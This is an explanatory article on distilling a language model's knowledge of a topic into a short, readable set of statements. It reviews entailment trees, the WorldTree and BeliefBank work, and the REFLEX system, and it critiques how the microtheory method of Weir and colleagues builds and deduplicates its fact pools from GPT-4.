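# Distilling a language model's knowledge of a topic into a short set of statements

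## What it means to write down a model's knowledge of a topic

A large language model such as OpenAI's GPT-4 stores what it has learned from text in numerical weights. Nobody can read what it has learned about gravity or kidney disease directly from those weights, so people have to ask it questions and look at the answers. Knowledge materialization is the attempt to turn what a model will state into a stored collection that people can read, search and correct. Some researchers want that collection to be as large as possible, while others want a small one, perhaps a few hundred sentences that hold the core of what the model will state about one subject.

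The best-known way to see the facts behind an answer is chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Each chain covers only one question. If someone asks why a loaded truck is harder to stop than a car, the model may write that heavier objects need more force to stop and that the truck is heavier. A question about a truck on a slope gets a separate chain in different words, with nothing linking it to the first. Even someone who reads a thousand of these chains has no overall account of the model's knowledge of mechanics, which makes it harder to decide whether to trust the model with the next question.

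*From Models to Microtheories* (Weir, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest attempt so far to go beyond single answers. The group, mostly from Johns Hopkins University and the Allen Institute for AI, presented the work at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in April 2025. They wanted a set of sentences that states a model's core knowledge of one topic, which they called a microtheory. It should be general, non-redundant, and concise enough for a person to read through. For example, it should include Newton's laws, without five wordings of the same law, and leave out sentences about the particular man in one exam question. They hoped that people would check the sentences and that programs would use them to support answers. They set out to articulate generalizations that the model "appears to have already formed", which is a weaker claim than that the model uses those generalizations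 when it answers.

### A topic as a distribution over questions

"The core of mechanics" is vague until someone specifies what mechanics includes. Weir and colleagues define a topic as a distribution over questions. It assigns a probability to every question that might come up under the heading, so some questions are common and others hardly ever appear. Researchers have only a sample from this distribution, usually a collection of exam questions. They build the microtheory from one part of the sample and test it on the rest. A statement belongs to the core of the topic to the extent that it helps answer many of the questions, so researchers can measure how fundamental it is by counting them.

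The definition leaves out a lot. Examiners choose the questions, so their habits shape the topic. If a school exam has twenty questions about weight on the Moon and none about tides, tides are not in the topic, even if the model could state a lot about them. Two exam boards can therefore produce two different topics, both called "mechanics". Frequency also stands in for importance, so a deep principle that the syllabus tests only once counts for little. A set of questions also lacks the order of a textbook, in which some ideas explain others. Knowledge that is more like a skill, such as seeing when friction is small enough to ignore, is included only if a sentence about it helps someone reach an answer.

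### Entailment, trees and bases

Counting which statements help requires defining when a statement supports an answer. Here, support means textual entailment, which holds when a reader would reasonably infer one sentence from one or more others.

Suppose an exam asks which needs more force to stop in a given distance, a truck or a car moving at the same speed. The first step is to rewrite the question and one of its answer options as a declarative sentence, the hypothesis: "The truck needs more force than the car to stop in the same distance." Four statements support it:

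- Stopping from the same speed in the same distance takes the same deceleration.
- A heavier object needs more force for the same deceleration.
- A truck is heavier than a car.
- The truck and the car are moving at the same speed.

The first two statements together entail an intermediate conclusion, that a heavier object needs more force to stop from the same speed in the same distance. This conclusion and the other two statements entail the hypothesis. An entailment tree is a diagram of this reasoning, with the hypothesis at the root, the four statements as leaves and the intermediate conclusion in between. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first dataset of such multistep trees. Annotators wrote 1,840 of them for school science questions, with about three steps per tree, and spent about twenty minutes on each question. An entailment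 engine is a program that searches a store of text for trees that support a given hypothesis.

The leaves of one tree form a basis for the hypothesis, and a hypothesis may have several bases. If "Force equals mass times acceleration" replaces the second statement above, a reader can still reach the conclusion, so this hypothesis has two alternative bases. The fourth statement differs from the others because it comes from the question and would be useless in a general list. Dalvi and colleagues encountered many questions about particular situations and noted that some trees need scenario facts like this one.

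When an engine finds a tree whose leaves all lie in the given texts, the hypothesis is grounded in those texts, but it may still be false. If the texts contain a false sentence, valid steps can lead from it to a false answer. Korman, Mack and colleagues point out in *Defining Textual Entailment* (2018) that a person can properly infer "The moon is made of cheese" from "The moon is made of green cheese" and believe neither.

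Much depends on what "reasonably infer" means, and nobody has a full formal definition of it. Under the usual definition, which comes from a series of public competitions that began in 2005, a text entails a hypothesis if a human reading the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* restates this definition and acknowledges that it assumes a common human understanding of language.

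Logic does not supply a better definition of what a text implies. Korman and colleagues show that any reader will infer "There are Algerians in France" from "There are Algerians in Paris", although this does not follow by logic alone, since Paris could have belonged to another country. Logic also allows too much, because the axioms of arithmetic imply theorems that take a hundred steps to prove, and no reader would infer those at a glance. The competition definition also allows too much. A reader told that John entered a million-ticket raffle will infer that he most probably lost, yet the text leaves open who won. Korman and colleagues instead ask whether a typical reader in a given group would be justified in inferring the hypothesis itself, rather than only that it is probable. A chemist would be justified in inferring the formula of ferrous sulfate heptahydrate from its name, but most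 people would not.

Two of their findings apply to trees. Entailment is not transitive, because every line of a long proof can be obvious from the line before while the last line is far from obvious given the first. A list of a tree's leaves without the intermediate conclusions may therefore convince nobody. Entailment is also not monotonic, which means that extra text can cancel an inference. In their example, from a children's book, the sentence "And the tree was happy" is immediately followed by "But not really." An engine that assembles four sentences out of many thousands does not check them against all the others, so it can easily miss a qualification stored elsewhere.

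In practice, people mark example steps as valid or invalid, and developers train a model to judge entailment by imitating those marks. But the people often disagree. Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, compared two earlier datasets, in which pairs of annotators gave the same verdict on 70% and 61% of the steps. They wrote a much stricter guide, with more than thirty conditions covering the relevance, truth and redundancy of each premise, and agreement rose to 79%. On Krippendorff's alpha, which discounts agreement by chance and reaches 1 when annotators agree perfectly, the best earlier dataset scored 0.34 and theirs 0.53, so annotators still don't share a settled concept of entailment. Only 27% of the steps in their data, all proposed by ChatGPT or GPT-4, passed the stricter test, though some of those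 steps were part of arguments for wrong answers and deserved to fail. A result such as "the engine grounded this answer" means only that a trained classifier accepted every step.

### The dropped pencil

To predict that a pencil will fall when someone lets go of it, one needs to know both that gravity pulls objects towards the Earth and that a pencil is denser than air. Weir and colleagues use this case to show that the principle about gravity is not enough by itself. A helium balloon released in the same room is subject to the same gravity, but it rises.

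The principle of gravity helps answer questions about spoons, apples and hailstones, including questions nobody has written yet, while a fact about the density of pencils helps only with questions about pencils. A finite list of principles could settle endlessly many questions if something else supplied the incidental facts. But no finite set of sentences can answer every question on a topic, because there are endless kinds of object and each brings a fact that the principles do not imply. Weir and colleagues therefore pair a microtheory with a large general corpus such as Wikipedia, which they hope will supply the incidental facts.

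Even in school science, reasoning relies on principles less than one might expect. Dalvi and colleagues examined 100 steps from their trees and estimated that about a third applied a rule of the subject, such as the rule that two species with similar characteristics may share an ancestor. Many of the other steps were simpler. For example, one turns a sentence about reflective objects into a sentence about mirrors, because a mirror is a reflective object.

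### Microtheories in Cyc, and what changed

The word "microtheory" comes from Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat and Mary Shepherd began in 1984 to write common sense into a computer by hand, in formal logic. Lenat (1995) reports in *CYC* that the work had by then taken a person-century and produced about a million assertions, such as "You have to be awake to eat."

At first the staff stripped each assertion of as much context as they could and put them all in one common pool. This worked badly because almost nothing in common sense holds everywhere. Lenat observes that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. There are exceptions even to this, since hearts are visible during heart surgery and noses are not visible in total darkness. So the staff began to tag every assertion with the contexts in which it held, and they wrote small theories, called microtheories, each with its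 own context and assumptions. Cyc had several theories of time, for example, rather than a single correct one. Lenat and Guha (1990) reviewed the first five years in *CYC*, a midterm report, where microtheories first appeared, according to Yuret (1997) in *Microtheories*. Blair, Guha and Pratt published a technical report in 1992, *Microtheories: An Ontological Engineer's Guide*, which Weir and colleagues cite for the term. By 1996 Cyc had more than 500 microtheories.

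Consistency was a large part of the motive for separate microtheories. In classical logic a contradiction proves everything, so, as Yuret explains, a system that held a naive and a formal theory of physics together would become useless if the two disagreed about a single case. Keeping them in separate microtheories avoids this. The other attraction was that a theory could be reused. *Knowledge Patterns* (Clark, Thompson and Porter, 2020), a chapter first printed in 2004, describes a self-contained theory as a piece of "computational clockwork". Its example is a theory of containers, with the axiom that free space equals capacity minus occupied space. With its symbols renamed, the same axiom can give the free memory in a computer or the number of free expansion slots. Peter Clark also co-wrote the 2024 paper, and its microtheories are likewise meant to be small but widely useful.

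English statements use little of the machinery of formal logic. Anyone who can read English can read them, and a language model can write them. But they leave readers to infer distinctions that logic must make explicit. Lenat and Marcus (2023) remark in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* that "Every Swede has a king" and "Every Swede has a mother" have the same grammar, but all Swedes share one king and do not share a mother. A logician must write a different formula for each, whereas an entailment engine gets two similar sentences and needs background knowledge about families to interpret them correctly.

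A store of sentences can also hold a contradiction without supporting every other claim, because no reader infers that El Paso is the capital of Texas from the claim that Oswego both is and is not the capital of New York. That removes the original reason for separating microtheories, and most of the separation is gone. In Cyc, a context is an object with its assumptions listed. Weir and colleagues treat a microtheory as a flat index of statements for retrieval, so if a sentence holds only near the Earth's surface, that condition has to be written into the sentence or it goes unrecorded.

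Logic also takes a lot of work to write, though this drawback is fading. In *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models*, Higuera Ruiz, Hofmarcher and Leoveanu-Condrei (2026) gave models an empty file, one hour and a solver for a logic-programming language, and asked for a complete theory for answering questions about images. On questions about real photographs, the theories written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored between 92.8% and 98.8%, compared with 77.5% for a handwritten theory and 41.8% for GPT-5's. But the datasets' annotations had already turned every scene and question into logical facts, so the models only had to write rules for the operations that appeared in them. A school science question is written in English, and a person or program would have to translate it into logic first. Writing the knowledge as English sentences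 avoids this translation, but inference then depends on a classifier's predictions.

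## Forerunners: a hand-written science corpus and belief graphs for single questions

Researchers at the University of Arizona wrote the WorldTree corpus by hand before anyone tried to extract the core of a topic from a language model. It contains facts that explain the answers to school science exams. A few years later, a group at the Allen Institute for AI tested which statements language models would label true. People from both groups later worked on microtheories, and Weir and colleagues describe their method as a way to automate building a corpus like WorldTree.

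### Writing the facts by hand

*WorldTree* (Jansen, Wainwright and colleagues, 2018) explained the answers to 1,680 questions from American exams for the third to fifth grades. *WorldTree V2* (Xie, Thiem and colleagues, 2020) added middle-school questions and brought the total to 5,114.

Each explanation is a set of short facts. One question is about what happens to the molecules of water as it starts to freeze, and the answer is that they decrease in speed. Two of the facts behind this answer are central, meaning they state the principles being tested: freezing turns a liquid into a solid by removing heat energy, and the molecules of a substance slow down as its temperature falls. Grounding facts connect the principles to the case, for example that water is a substance. A third type, "lexical glue", includes the fact that slowing down means decreasing speed. These facts are included because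 every fact had to share words with the question, the answer or another fact in the explanation. The average explanation has 5.6 facts, of which only 2.4 are central.

The annotators tried to write explanations that a five-year-old could follow, so they had to state facts that adults rarely mention, such as that trees are plants. They entered each fact as a row in a table for one kind of relation, such as parts, causes or requirements, and laid out the tables so that every row reads as an English sentence. Before writing a new fact, they had to search the tables for one they could reuse. A second annotator then reviewed each explanation. Writing and reviewing an explanation took about fifteen minutes per question, and the 2020 expansion took about 1,000 hours. Each annotator on the first version also needed about 60 hours of training.

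The expanded corpus has 66 tables containing 9,216 facts, 7,737 of which appear in at least one explanation. Because the annotators reused facts wherever they could, counting the explanations that contain a fact gives an estimate of how general it is. The most reused fact, "An animal is a kind of organism", appears in 179 explanations, while many facts appear in only one, such as the fact that fiberglass is made of glass and plastic. But the most reused facts are not always the ones that matter most to a scientist. The fact about animals is a classification that few teachers would call a principle of biology, while the facts used only once include basic science, such as the fact that chromosomes contain thousands of genes.

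To estimate how many facts would cover the whole subject, Jansen and colleagues drew random subsets of their questions, counted the distinct facts each subset needed, and extrapolated the curve of facts against questions. For elementary science, it levelled off at about 6,000 facts. Two years later, Xie and colleagues included middle-school questions and estimated between 14,000 and 25,000 facts, which would mean that their corpus covered 30% to 55% of the subject. The range is wide because several different curves fit the data almost perfectly but diverge beyond it. Both estimates also assume that examiners will keep varying their examples about as much as they do now. If a question asks about the leaves of an orchid instead of an oak, for example, the explanation needs another grounding fact, about orchids.

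Xie and colleagues also moved towards smaller, topical sets by making 344 patterns of facts on themes such as bird migration and the formation of sedimentary rock. An annotator began with a few facts on a theme, such as changes of state, and a program collected the other facts from every explanation that contained one of them. The annotator kept the relevant facts and repeated the search with the longer list. Each pattern took ten to fifteen minutes to make. The patterns have 11 slots on average, and each slot can hold one of several interchangeable facts.

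WorldTree's explanations are unordered, however, so a reader can see which facts belong to an answer but not how they combine. Two sentences can share a word without supporting any conclusion together. Dalvi and colleagues added the missing structure in EntailmentBank, a dataset of entailment trees. Three trained annotators started from WorldTree facts, added any that were missing, and joined them into 5,881 entailment steps, which another annotator reviewed. Building the dataset took about 600 paid hours.

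Dalvi and colleagues then trained a model with 11 billion parameters to produce such trees. When they gave it exactly the right leaves, 35% of its trees matched the annotators' tree exactly. That fell to 26% when they mixed in irrelevant sentences, and to 2.9% when the leaves had to come from the full corpus. The scoring was harsh because a question can have several valid trees. When people judged 50 trees from the easiest task, they accepted 58%. But the corpus search was a real weakness, since it found only about two-thirds of the sentences a tree needed. EntailmentBank was most useful as training material for later systems, and Weir and colleagues put examples from it into their prompt for GPT-4. Like WorldTree, it records what people know about science rather than what a model has learned.

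### Asking the model what it accepts

In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) studied a model's own knowledge. They counted a statement as the model's belief if the model answered "yes" when asked whether it was true. They asked a model called Macaw thousands of such questions about 85 animals and plants and stored the answers. Macaw accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. The false statements it accepted included "A poodle is a bathroom."

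Kassner and colleagues corrected the answers using 2,612 rules, taken largely from a public database of common-sense knowledge. Some rules are implications, such as that a dog has a tail, and others are exclusions, such as that nothing is both a bird and a fish. A program called a constraint solver then searched for a way to make the answers fit the rules with the least overall change. Macaw had answered that a pine is a plant and also that it is a vertebrate. Rejecting "plant" would have contradicted other answers, such as that a pine is a tree, so the solver rejected "vertebrate".

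Consistency, measured as the share of applicable rules that the answers obeyed, rose from 72.5% to 96.0%. Accuracy also improved. The F1 score, which rewards accepting true statements and penalizes accepting false ones, rose from 69.3 to 85.8. Part of that gain came from the way the test was labelled. People labelled only the statements that no other statement implied, and the researchers used the rules to work out further labels, so a system that obeyed the rules was bound to do well. The solver also introduced mistakes. Macaw had correctly rejected "a rat is a cat", but the solver reversed that answer because there were enough weak hints in favor of it, such as that rats have tails and catch mice.

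BeliefBank kept the answers to all its questions in one growing store, and the researchers could feed them back to the model as reminders. But people had to supply the rules, which limited the system to a small domain of simple sentences. In the next system, Entailer, the model wrote its own reasons.

Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Entailer*, trained one model to write premises that might entail a hypothesis, score whether a statement is true, and score whether a step is valid. EntailmentBank has only good steps, so they also had an early version argue for wrong answers, for example that a rabbit has six legs because a rabbit is an animal and animals have six legs. Crowdworkers marked the false premises and invalid steps, and the researchers trained the final model on those marks as well.

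Entailer scores an argument by multiplying the scores of its premises by the score of the inference step. Suppose the model gives "A suit of armor conducts electricity" a score of 0.6. It then writes two premises, that a suit of armor is made of metal and that metals conduct electricity, and scores them at 0.95 and 0.9 and the step at 0.95. The product is about 0.81, which is higher than the direct answer's 0.6, so the program keeps the argument. It then tries to support each premise in the same way, and stops when further reasons no longer raise the score.

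The arguments hardly changed how often the model was right. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, accuracy was 75.2% with or without them. On QuaRTz, a set of questions about how one quantity affects another, it was 75.4% with them and 74.1% without. Six annotators judged that the conclusion clearly followed in over 70% of Entailer's arguments, compared with 34% of Macaw's explanations, but all six worked at the researchers' institute and saw only explanations of correct answers.

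Entailer's premises came from the model, with no outside source to confirm them. Weir, Clark and Van Durme (2024) later built *NELLIE*, an engine whose trees had to end in WorldTree facts, and it had to consider hundreds or thousands of possible steps where Entailer considered a couple of dozen at most. Entailer also had no way to deal with contradictions. The model could accept a statement in one argument and its opposite in another, and Tafjord and colleagues acknowledged that this made it less clear what the model believed.

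### Repairing contradictions with a constraint solver

*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) presents REFLEX, which combines Entailer's self-written reasons with BeliefBank's solver. One of its example questions is whether a giraffe or a spider gives live birth. When asked about each animal separately, the model answered yes to both and was more confident about the spider. REFLEX handles such questions in four stages.

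1. **Writing reasons.** A program turns each answer option into a hypothesis, and the model writes statements that together might entail it. It then writes reasons for those statements, and so on to a depth of five. The program also adds the negation of each statement, and the model writes reasons for the negations too.
2. **Asking for beliefs.** The model labels each statement true or false, with a confidence. It also scores each entailment step, which becomes a rule: if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true.
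3. **Adding constraints.** Exactly one of a statement and its negation should be true. At least one answer option must be true, and preferably only one. The result is a belief graph, a network of statements and the rules that connect them, with more than 350 nodes for the average question.
4. **Finding the cheapest repair.** Changing the label of a statement *s* costs *c*(*s*), the model's confidence in the original label. Breaking a rule *r* costs *c*(*r*), the weight of that rule. The solver looks for the set of labels that minimizes

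   total cost = sum of *c*(*s*) over changed labels + sum of *c*(*r*) over broken rules.

This is a standard problem called weighted MaxSAT, and the solver finds an exact optimum in under a millisecond. Nearly all the computing time goes into building the graph, because each call to the model takes about two seconds.

Another question asks what heating ice will do. The model rejected the correct option, that it will leave a puddle. But it accepted that heating ice makes it melt, that melting produces a puddle, and that these two statements entail the correct option. It also rejected the negation, that heating ice will not leave a puddle. Suppose the model's confidence in rejecting the correct option is 0.3, and every other label and rule has a weight of 0.8. Keeping every label unchanged breaks two rules, for a total penalty of 1.6. Accepting the correct option removes both conflicts for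 a penalty of 0.3, while any other repair has a penalty of at least 0.8. Ignoring the other answer options, the solver therefore accepts the correct option. In the actual run, REFLEX also accepted it and answered correctly.

Kassner and colleagues tested REFLEX on three sets of multiple-choice questions, with Entailer's as the underlying model. They again measured consistency as the share of applicable rules that the labels satisfy.

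| Test set | Questions | Consistency, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 339 | 87.0% → 96.1% | 79.4% → 79.9% |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 88.2% → 95.9% | 74.0% → 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 784 | 85.7% → 96.6% | 80.2% → 80.0% |

The rise in consistency is unsurprising, since the solver is designed to reduce conflicts. Accuracy is a more independent check, and it barely changed. The gain on OpenBookQA was five questions, and the changes on the other two sets were fewer than two questions each. Accuracy had risen by 3.2 points on the separate EntailmentBank questions that the researchers used to tune the weights, but most of that gain did not carry over. The constraints that pair statements with their negations raised consistency the most. Consistency on EntailmentBank fell from 96.1% to 90.4% when the researchers hid those constraints from the solver, and to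 93.8% when they hid the entailment rules instead.

A consistent set of beliefs can still be false. In one case, the model correctly rejected the claim that river deltas could always provide fresh water. But it was confident that a delta is a kind of water reservoir and that a reservoir could always provide fresh water, so the solver reversed the correct answer to fit these two false beliefs. Kassner and colleagues examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong and attributed about 30% of the failures to false beliefs that remained after the repair. In about another 30%, the model never generated a statement needed to reach the right answer. When asked what a human cannot survive losing, REFLEX chose a lung instead of the liver because the graph had no statement that a person can live with one lung.

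REFLEX builds a new graph for every question, which is a bigger limitation for anyone who wants an account of a whole topic. The model might accept a statement about magnetism in one graph while the solver rejects it in another, and nothing would reconcile the two. Kassner and colleagues left building a graph that persists across questions to future work. Weir and colleagues call the output of such systems "disconnected slices" of a model's knowledge.

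The microtheory method pools statements from hundreds of questions, which makes recurring principles visible. It prompts GPT-4 for statements that the model believes to be true but, unlike REFLEX, doesn't then ask the model about each statement separately or check the statements for contradictions. A microtheory can therefore include a statement that GPT-4 would reject if asked about it directly, or two statements that cannot both be true.

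## Getting GPT-4 to list facts and removing the repeats

Weir and colleagues took questions from ARC, a collection of multiple-choice questions from school science exams, and MedQA, a collection of questions from medical licensing exams in the United States. They had GPT-4 list facts that could help answer each training question. They then put the general statements from these lists into one fact pool for science and another for medicine, and removed the repeats.

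### Sorting questions into topics

A microtheory can help with new questions only if they need some of the same knowledge as the questions it came from. Questions that need the same knowledge may share almost no words. For example, a question about a student pushing a shopping cart and one about a truck approaching a stop sign may both depend on Newton's second law. So a language model wrote a caption for each question, stating the core fact behind it, and a program then grouped the captions instead of the questions.

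The program compared captions by their embeddings. An embedding model turns a sentence into a list of numbers, or vector, and tends to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors *a* and *b* point in the same direction:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Here *a* · *b* is the dot product and |*a*| is the length of *a*. Identical sentences score 1, and unrelated ones usually score close to 0. The program grouped captions greedily, with a minimum similarity of 0.6. A language model named each group, and the program then grouped the names the same way to form broader topics.

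This produced nine science topics, including "Genetics and Evolution" and "Plant Growth and Reproduction", and four medical ones, including "The Effects of Smoking on Health" and "Kidney Function and Disorders". The science set has 854 training questions, 127 development questions (typically used for tuning) and 249 test questions. The medical set has 641, 94 and 186.

The questions from both exams were chosen because a model's captions for them were similar, rather than at random, so they probably share more knowledge than the questions in the full collections do. The test questions come from the same topics as the training questions. This fairly tests whether statements carry over within a topic, but it may make school science and medicine look easier to condense than they are.

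Weir and colleagues describe building microtheories from each topic's training questions, but their published results combine the topics. They report pool sizes for all of science and all of medicine, and their sample of science statements mixes genetics with rocks and the Earth's rotation. A science microtheory of 100 statements therefore has only about eleven for each topic.

### A list of facts, then a proof

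A June 2023 version of GPT-4 received the prompt, which contains worked examples followed by a new question with each answer option rewritten as a hypothesis. The model has to list facts it believes to be "logical and true about the world", use them to prove one of the hypotheses with an entailment tree, and give its answer.

One worked example asks which action is most likely part of a test for the hardness of a mineral sample. The options are heating the sample on a hot plate, scratching it with a nail, hitting it with a hammer and shining a bright light on it. The example lists 25 facts, but its proof uses only four:

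- Scratching is an example of breaking something down.
- A hard material can break down a soft one.
- A mineral is a kind of material.
- Hardness measures how well a mineral resists scratching.

In the proof, the first two statements lead to the conclusion that a hard material can scratch a soft one. Adding the third gives the conclusion that if one mineral can scratch another, the scratched one is softer. Combining this with the fourth gives the hypothesis about the nail. The last step doesn't strictly follow, because a nail is not a mineral.

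Some of the other 21 facts would have been useful, such as "a material that scratches easily has low hardness". Others have nothing to do with the question, such as "mineral nutrient is a kind of nutrient". All 25 facts come from WorldTree. For each new question, a program picks examples with similar wording from EntailmentBank, so even the medical questions get school science examples. The examples show GPT-4 how to write short, plain facts that can serve as premises, but the lists in them are much longer than any proof needs.

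The prompt requires at least six statements "for a QUERY", its word for a hypothesis. It is unclear whether this means six for each answer option or six for the hypothesis the model chooses. GPT-4's pools average about 24 general statements per science question and 26 per medical question, more than four times as many as in the average WorldTree explanation.

Some of the extra statements concern wrong answers. Weir and colleagues repeated the medical experiments with Mixtral, a model whose weights anyone can download, and they print its response to a question about a heavy drinker with stomach pain, weight loss and fatty stools. Mixtral chose the option that further tests would show calcium deposits in the pancreas. Its eleven facts also cover celiac disease and bacterial overgrowth in the small intestine, which belong to two of the other options, and such facts can help rule an option out.

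The researchers discard the model's proof and keep only the facts. Later, an entailment engine searches the pooled facts for its own entailment trees, which can combine facts that GPT-4 wrote for different questions. Asking for a proof may still improve the facts, because the prompt then specifies what they are for. But the proof itself cannot affect the list in the same response, since GPT-4 writes in order and the list comes first.

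The prompt also doesn't indicate which answer is correct. Weir and colleagues don't describe removing the facts GPT-4 listed for questions it answered wrongly, so facts that helped lead it to a wrong answer can enter the pool.

### Keeping only general statements

The prompt allows both general facts, such as "birds can fly", and facts about a particular case, such as "Tweety is a bird". In response to another prompt, the model labels each sentence as generic or context-specific, and only the generic sentences enter the pool. Leaving out the context-specific sentences does little harm, because the engine can take the details of a case from the text of the question.

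The filter made obvious mistakes on the medical questions, letting through statements about particular people. The engine's most used statement, applied to 45 training questions, begins "The severe smoker with an estimated 40 pack-year history". (A pack-year is a pack of cigarettes a day for one year.) The next most used, applied to 34, begins "The man's history of long-term smoking puts him at increased risk". Both are in a 100-statement medical microtheory, where a reader can't tell who the man is. The engine could use the statement about him for so many questions only by treating it as a claim about smokers in general.

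Other statements are general in form but still carry the details of one patient. One says "Blood pressure of 197/124 mm Hg is considered dangerously high", but few other patients will have exactly that reading. Another claims that someone who loses a job for being late has probably had some misfortune, such as alcohol abuse. A model would understandably label both statements generic, since neither mentions a particular person, but the engine used each for just one question.

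Six of the ten most used medical statements specify an amount of smoking, such as 25 or 50 pack-years, and a seventh is the one about the man. The other three read like textbook sentences. One, for example, is that long-term exposure to irritants such as tobacco smoke is the main risk factor for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. These ten may not be typical, since smoking is the largest medical topic, and Weir and colleagues do not report an error rate for the filter. None of the ten most used science statements has this fault, perhaps because school science questions rarely include a case history.

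### Deleting paraphrases

GPT-4 wrote each list without seeing the others, so it stated common principles again and again. The first removal pass looks for paraphrases, using cosine similarity with a threshold of 0.9. A program goes through the pool in order and deletes statement *f*ᵢ if there is a later statement *f*ⱼ for which

cos(*f*ᵢ, *f*ⱼ) > 0.9.

The last of several paraphrases survives, even if an earlier one was clearer.

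Weir and colleagues describe the embedding model as one trained to give high similarity to facts with the same meaning. Its Hugging Face page, *all-mpnet-base-v2*, describes it more broadly as an encoder for information retrieval, clustering and sentence similarity. Sentence Transformers' *Pretrained Models* lists it among "general purpose models", which were trained on more than a billion pairs of texts. A high score is therefore good evidence that two sentences are closely related, but weaker evidence that they make the same claim. Sentences about pressure rising and pressure falling may score high because they share a subject and most of their words. The strict threshold reduces the risk of deleting one of them by mistake, but it also leaves looser paraphrases in the list.

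The rule has another weakness, which would remain even with a perfect measure of similarity. Suppose the pool contains these three statements, in this order:

1. Plants need sunlight to grow.
2. Plants need sunlight and water to grow.
3. Plants need water to grow.

Suppose also that the first and second statements have a similarity of 0.92, the second and third also 0.92, and the first and third only 0.85. The program deletes the first statement because it is too similar to the second, and the second because it is too similar to the third, leaving only "Plants need water to grow". The need for sunlight is lost unless another sentence in the pool mentions it, even though the remaining statement was not similar enough to the first to replace it.

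The program would keep only the combined statement if it came last, and only the other two if it came first. Neither order would lose any information.

The statements at the two ends of such a chain can differ only so much. A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees, so two links can join statements up to about 52 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.62. That is barely above the 0.6 that was enough to put two captions in the same group. With three links, the cosine could fall as low as 0.22. Such extreme cases are unlikely, but shorter chains seem likely in a pool with dozens of sentences about one principle. Weir and colleagues do not report how often such chains occurred.

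The program could prevent the problem by comparing each statement only with those it has already kept. Every deleted statement would then have a close match among those that remain.

### Deleting statements that another one entails

The second pass deletes a statement if another statement entails it. A classifier takes two sentences and predicts whether the first entails the second. Entailment may hold in only one direction, so each pair needs two checks. The science pool has about 423 million ordered pairs, too many to run through a neural network one by one. The program therefore runs the classifier only on pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.3, a low threshold meant to exclude barely related sentences.

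For example, one of the mechanics statements diagrammed in Weir and colleagues is that gravity between two objects increases with their mass and decreases with the distance between them. If the pool also contains the statement that gravity weakens with distance, this pass should delete it, because the longer statement already implies it.

Two statements can also entail each other, as when paraphrases differ enough in wording to score below 0.9 and survive the first pass. Taken literally, the published rule would delete both. The program presumably skips statements it has already deleted, which would leave one, but the paper does not specify this.

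Weir and colleagues say that the two passes reduce redundancy and promote generalizability. They do the first, but they do the second only in a limited sense, because the program never rewrites a sentence. Suppose GPT-4 had written that puppies inherit their fur color and that children inherit their eye color. A biologist would replace both with the statement that offspring inherit physical traits from their parents. The program can keep that statement only if GPT-4 happened to write it for some question. In some other methods, the model does write new general rules.

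The second pass keeps the logically stronger of two sentences, meaning the one that entails the other. A sentence can be stronger because it states a broader law. For example, "Force equals mass times acceleration" is stronger than the same claim about shopping carts. A sentence can also be stronger because it contains more claims. "A and B" entails A, but A alone does not entail "A and B", so the pass keeps the longer sentence even when it is no more general.

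Some of the most used statements are long combinations of this kind. One explains how sedimentary rock forms, what sediment is, and what carries it. Another links chronic obstructive pulmonary disease to smoking and lists its symptoms. Both are in 100-statement microtheories. This pass favors sentences like them, but it is unclear whether they displaced shorter statements.

Combining many claims into one sentence shortens the list, but it gives the reader more to check in each sentence and makes each sentence more likely to contain a mistake. If two claims are independent and each has a 95% chance of being true, a sentence that combines them has about a 90% chance of being entirely true.

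Neither pass checks whether a statement is true, so a false broad law can cause the program to delete a true statement. For example, if GPT-4 had written "All metals are magnetic" for one question and "Iron is magnetic" for another, the program would delete the statement about iron because the false one entails it.

### How much the two passes removed

| | Science, GPT-4 | Medicine, GPT-4 | Medicine, Mixtral |
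|---|---|---|---|
| Training questions | 854 | 641 | 641 |
| Fact pool | 20,561 | 16,722 | 11,082 |
| Condensed pool | 8,722 | 10,908 | 8,183 |
| Share removed | 58% | 35% | 26% |

The percentages in the last row are calculated from the pool sizes that Weir and colleagues report. In their text, they write that the passes removed around 55% of the science statements and 25% of the medical ones. Rounding could explain the difference between 58% and 55% for science, but not between 35% and 25% for medicine. The 25% is close to the reduction for Mixtral, so it may come from a different run. The published tables don't show whether it does, but they are more precise than the text, so 58% and 35% are probably the better figures.

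Either way, the medical pool shrank much less. This is probably partly because medical exams draw on a wider range of facts, which Weir and colleagues conclude from how rarely the engine reused most of them. Patient details that the filter missed may also have contributed. For example, the pool includes one statement that a heavy smoker with 25 pack-years has a high risk of lung disease, and another that a history of 50 pack-years contributes to many health risks, including lung cancer. A doctor would take both to mean that heavy smoking damages health, but the numbers and the named risks differ, so neither statement clearly entails the other and both stayed in the pool.

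The condensed pools are still large. The science pool has nearly as many statements as WorldTree, though it came from about a sixth as many questions. It also still contains repeats. Of the ten statements the engine used most often for science, four are about the inheritance of traits and four are about the rotation of the Earth. One of the rotation statements defines it as "the movement of the Earth around a central point", which better describes an orbit.

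Newton's second law also survived in several versions. One part of a 200-statement science microtheory has five statements, most of them about that law. Weir and colleagues observe that the engine favors separate statements for separate uses, such as calculating a net force and working out the force needed to move an object. Both uses apply the same law, but the two passes compare only the sentences themselves. The next stage cuts the pool to a fixed size based on which questions each statement helps to answer.

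## Choosing which statements to keep

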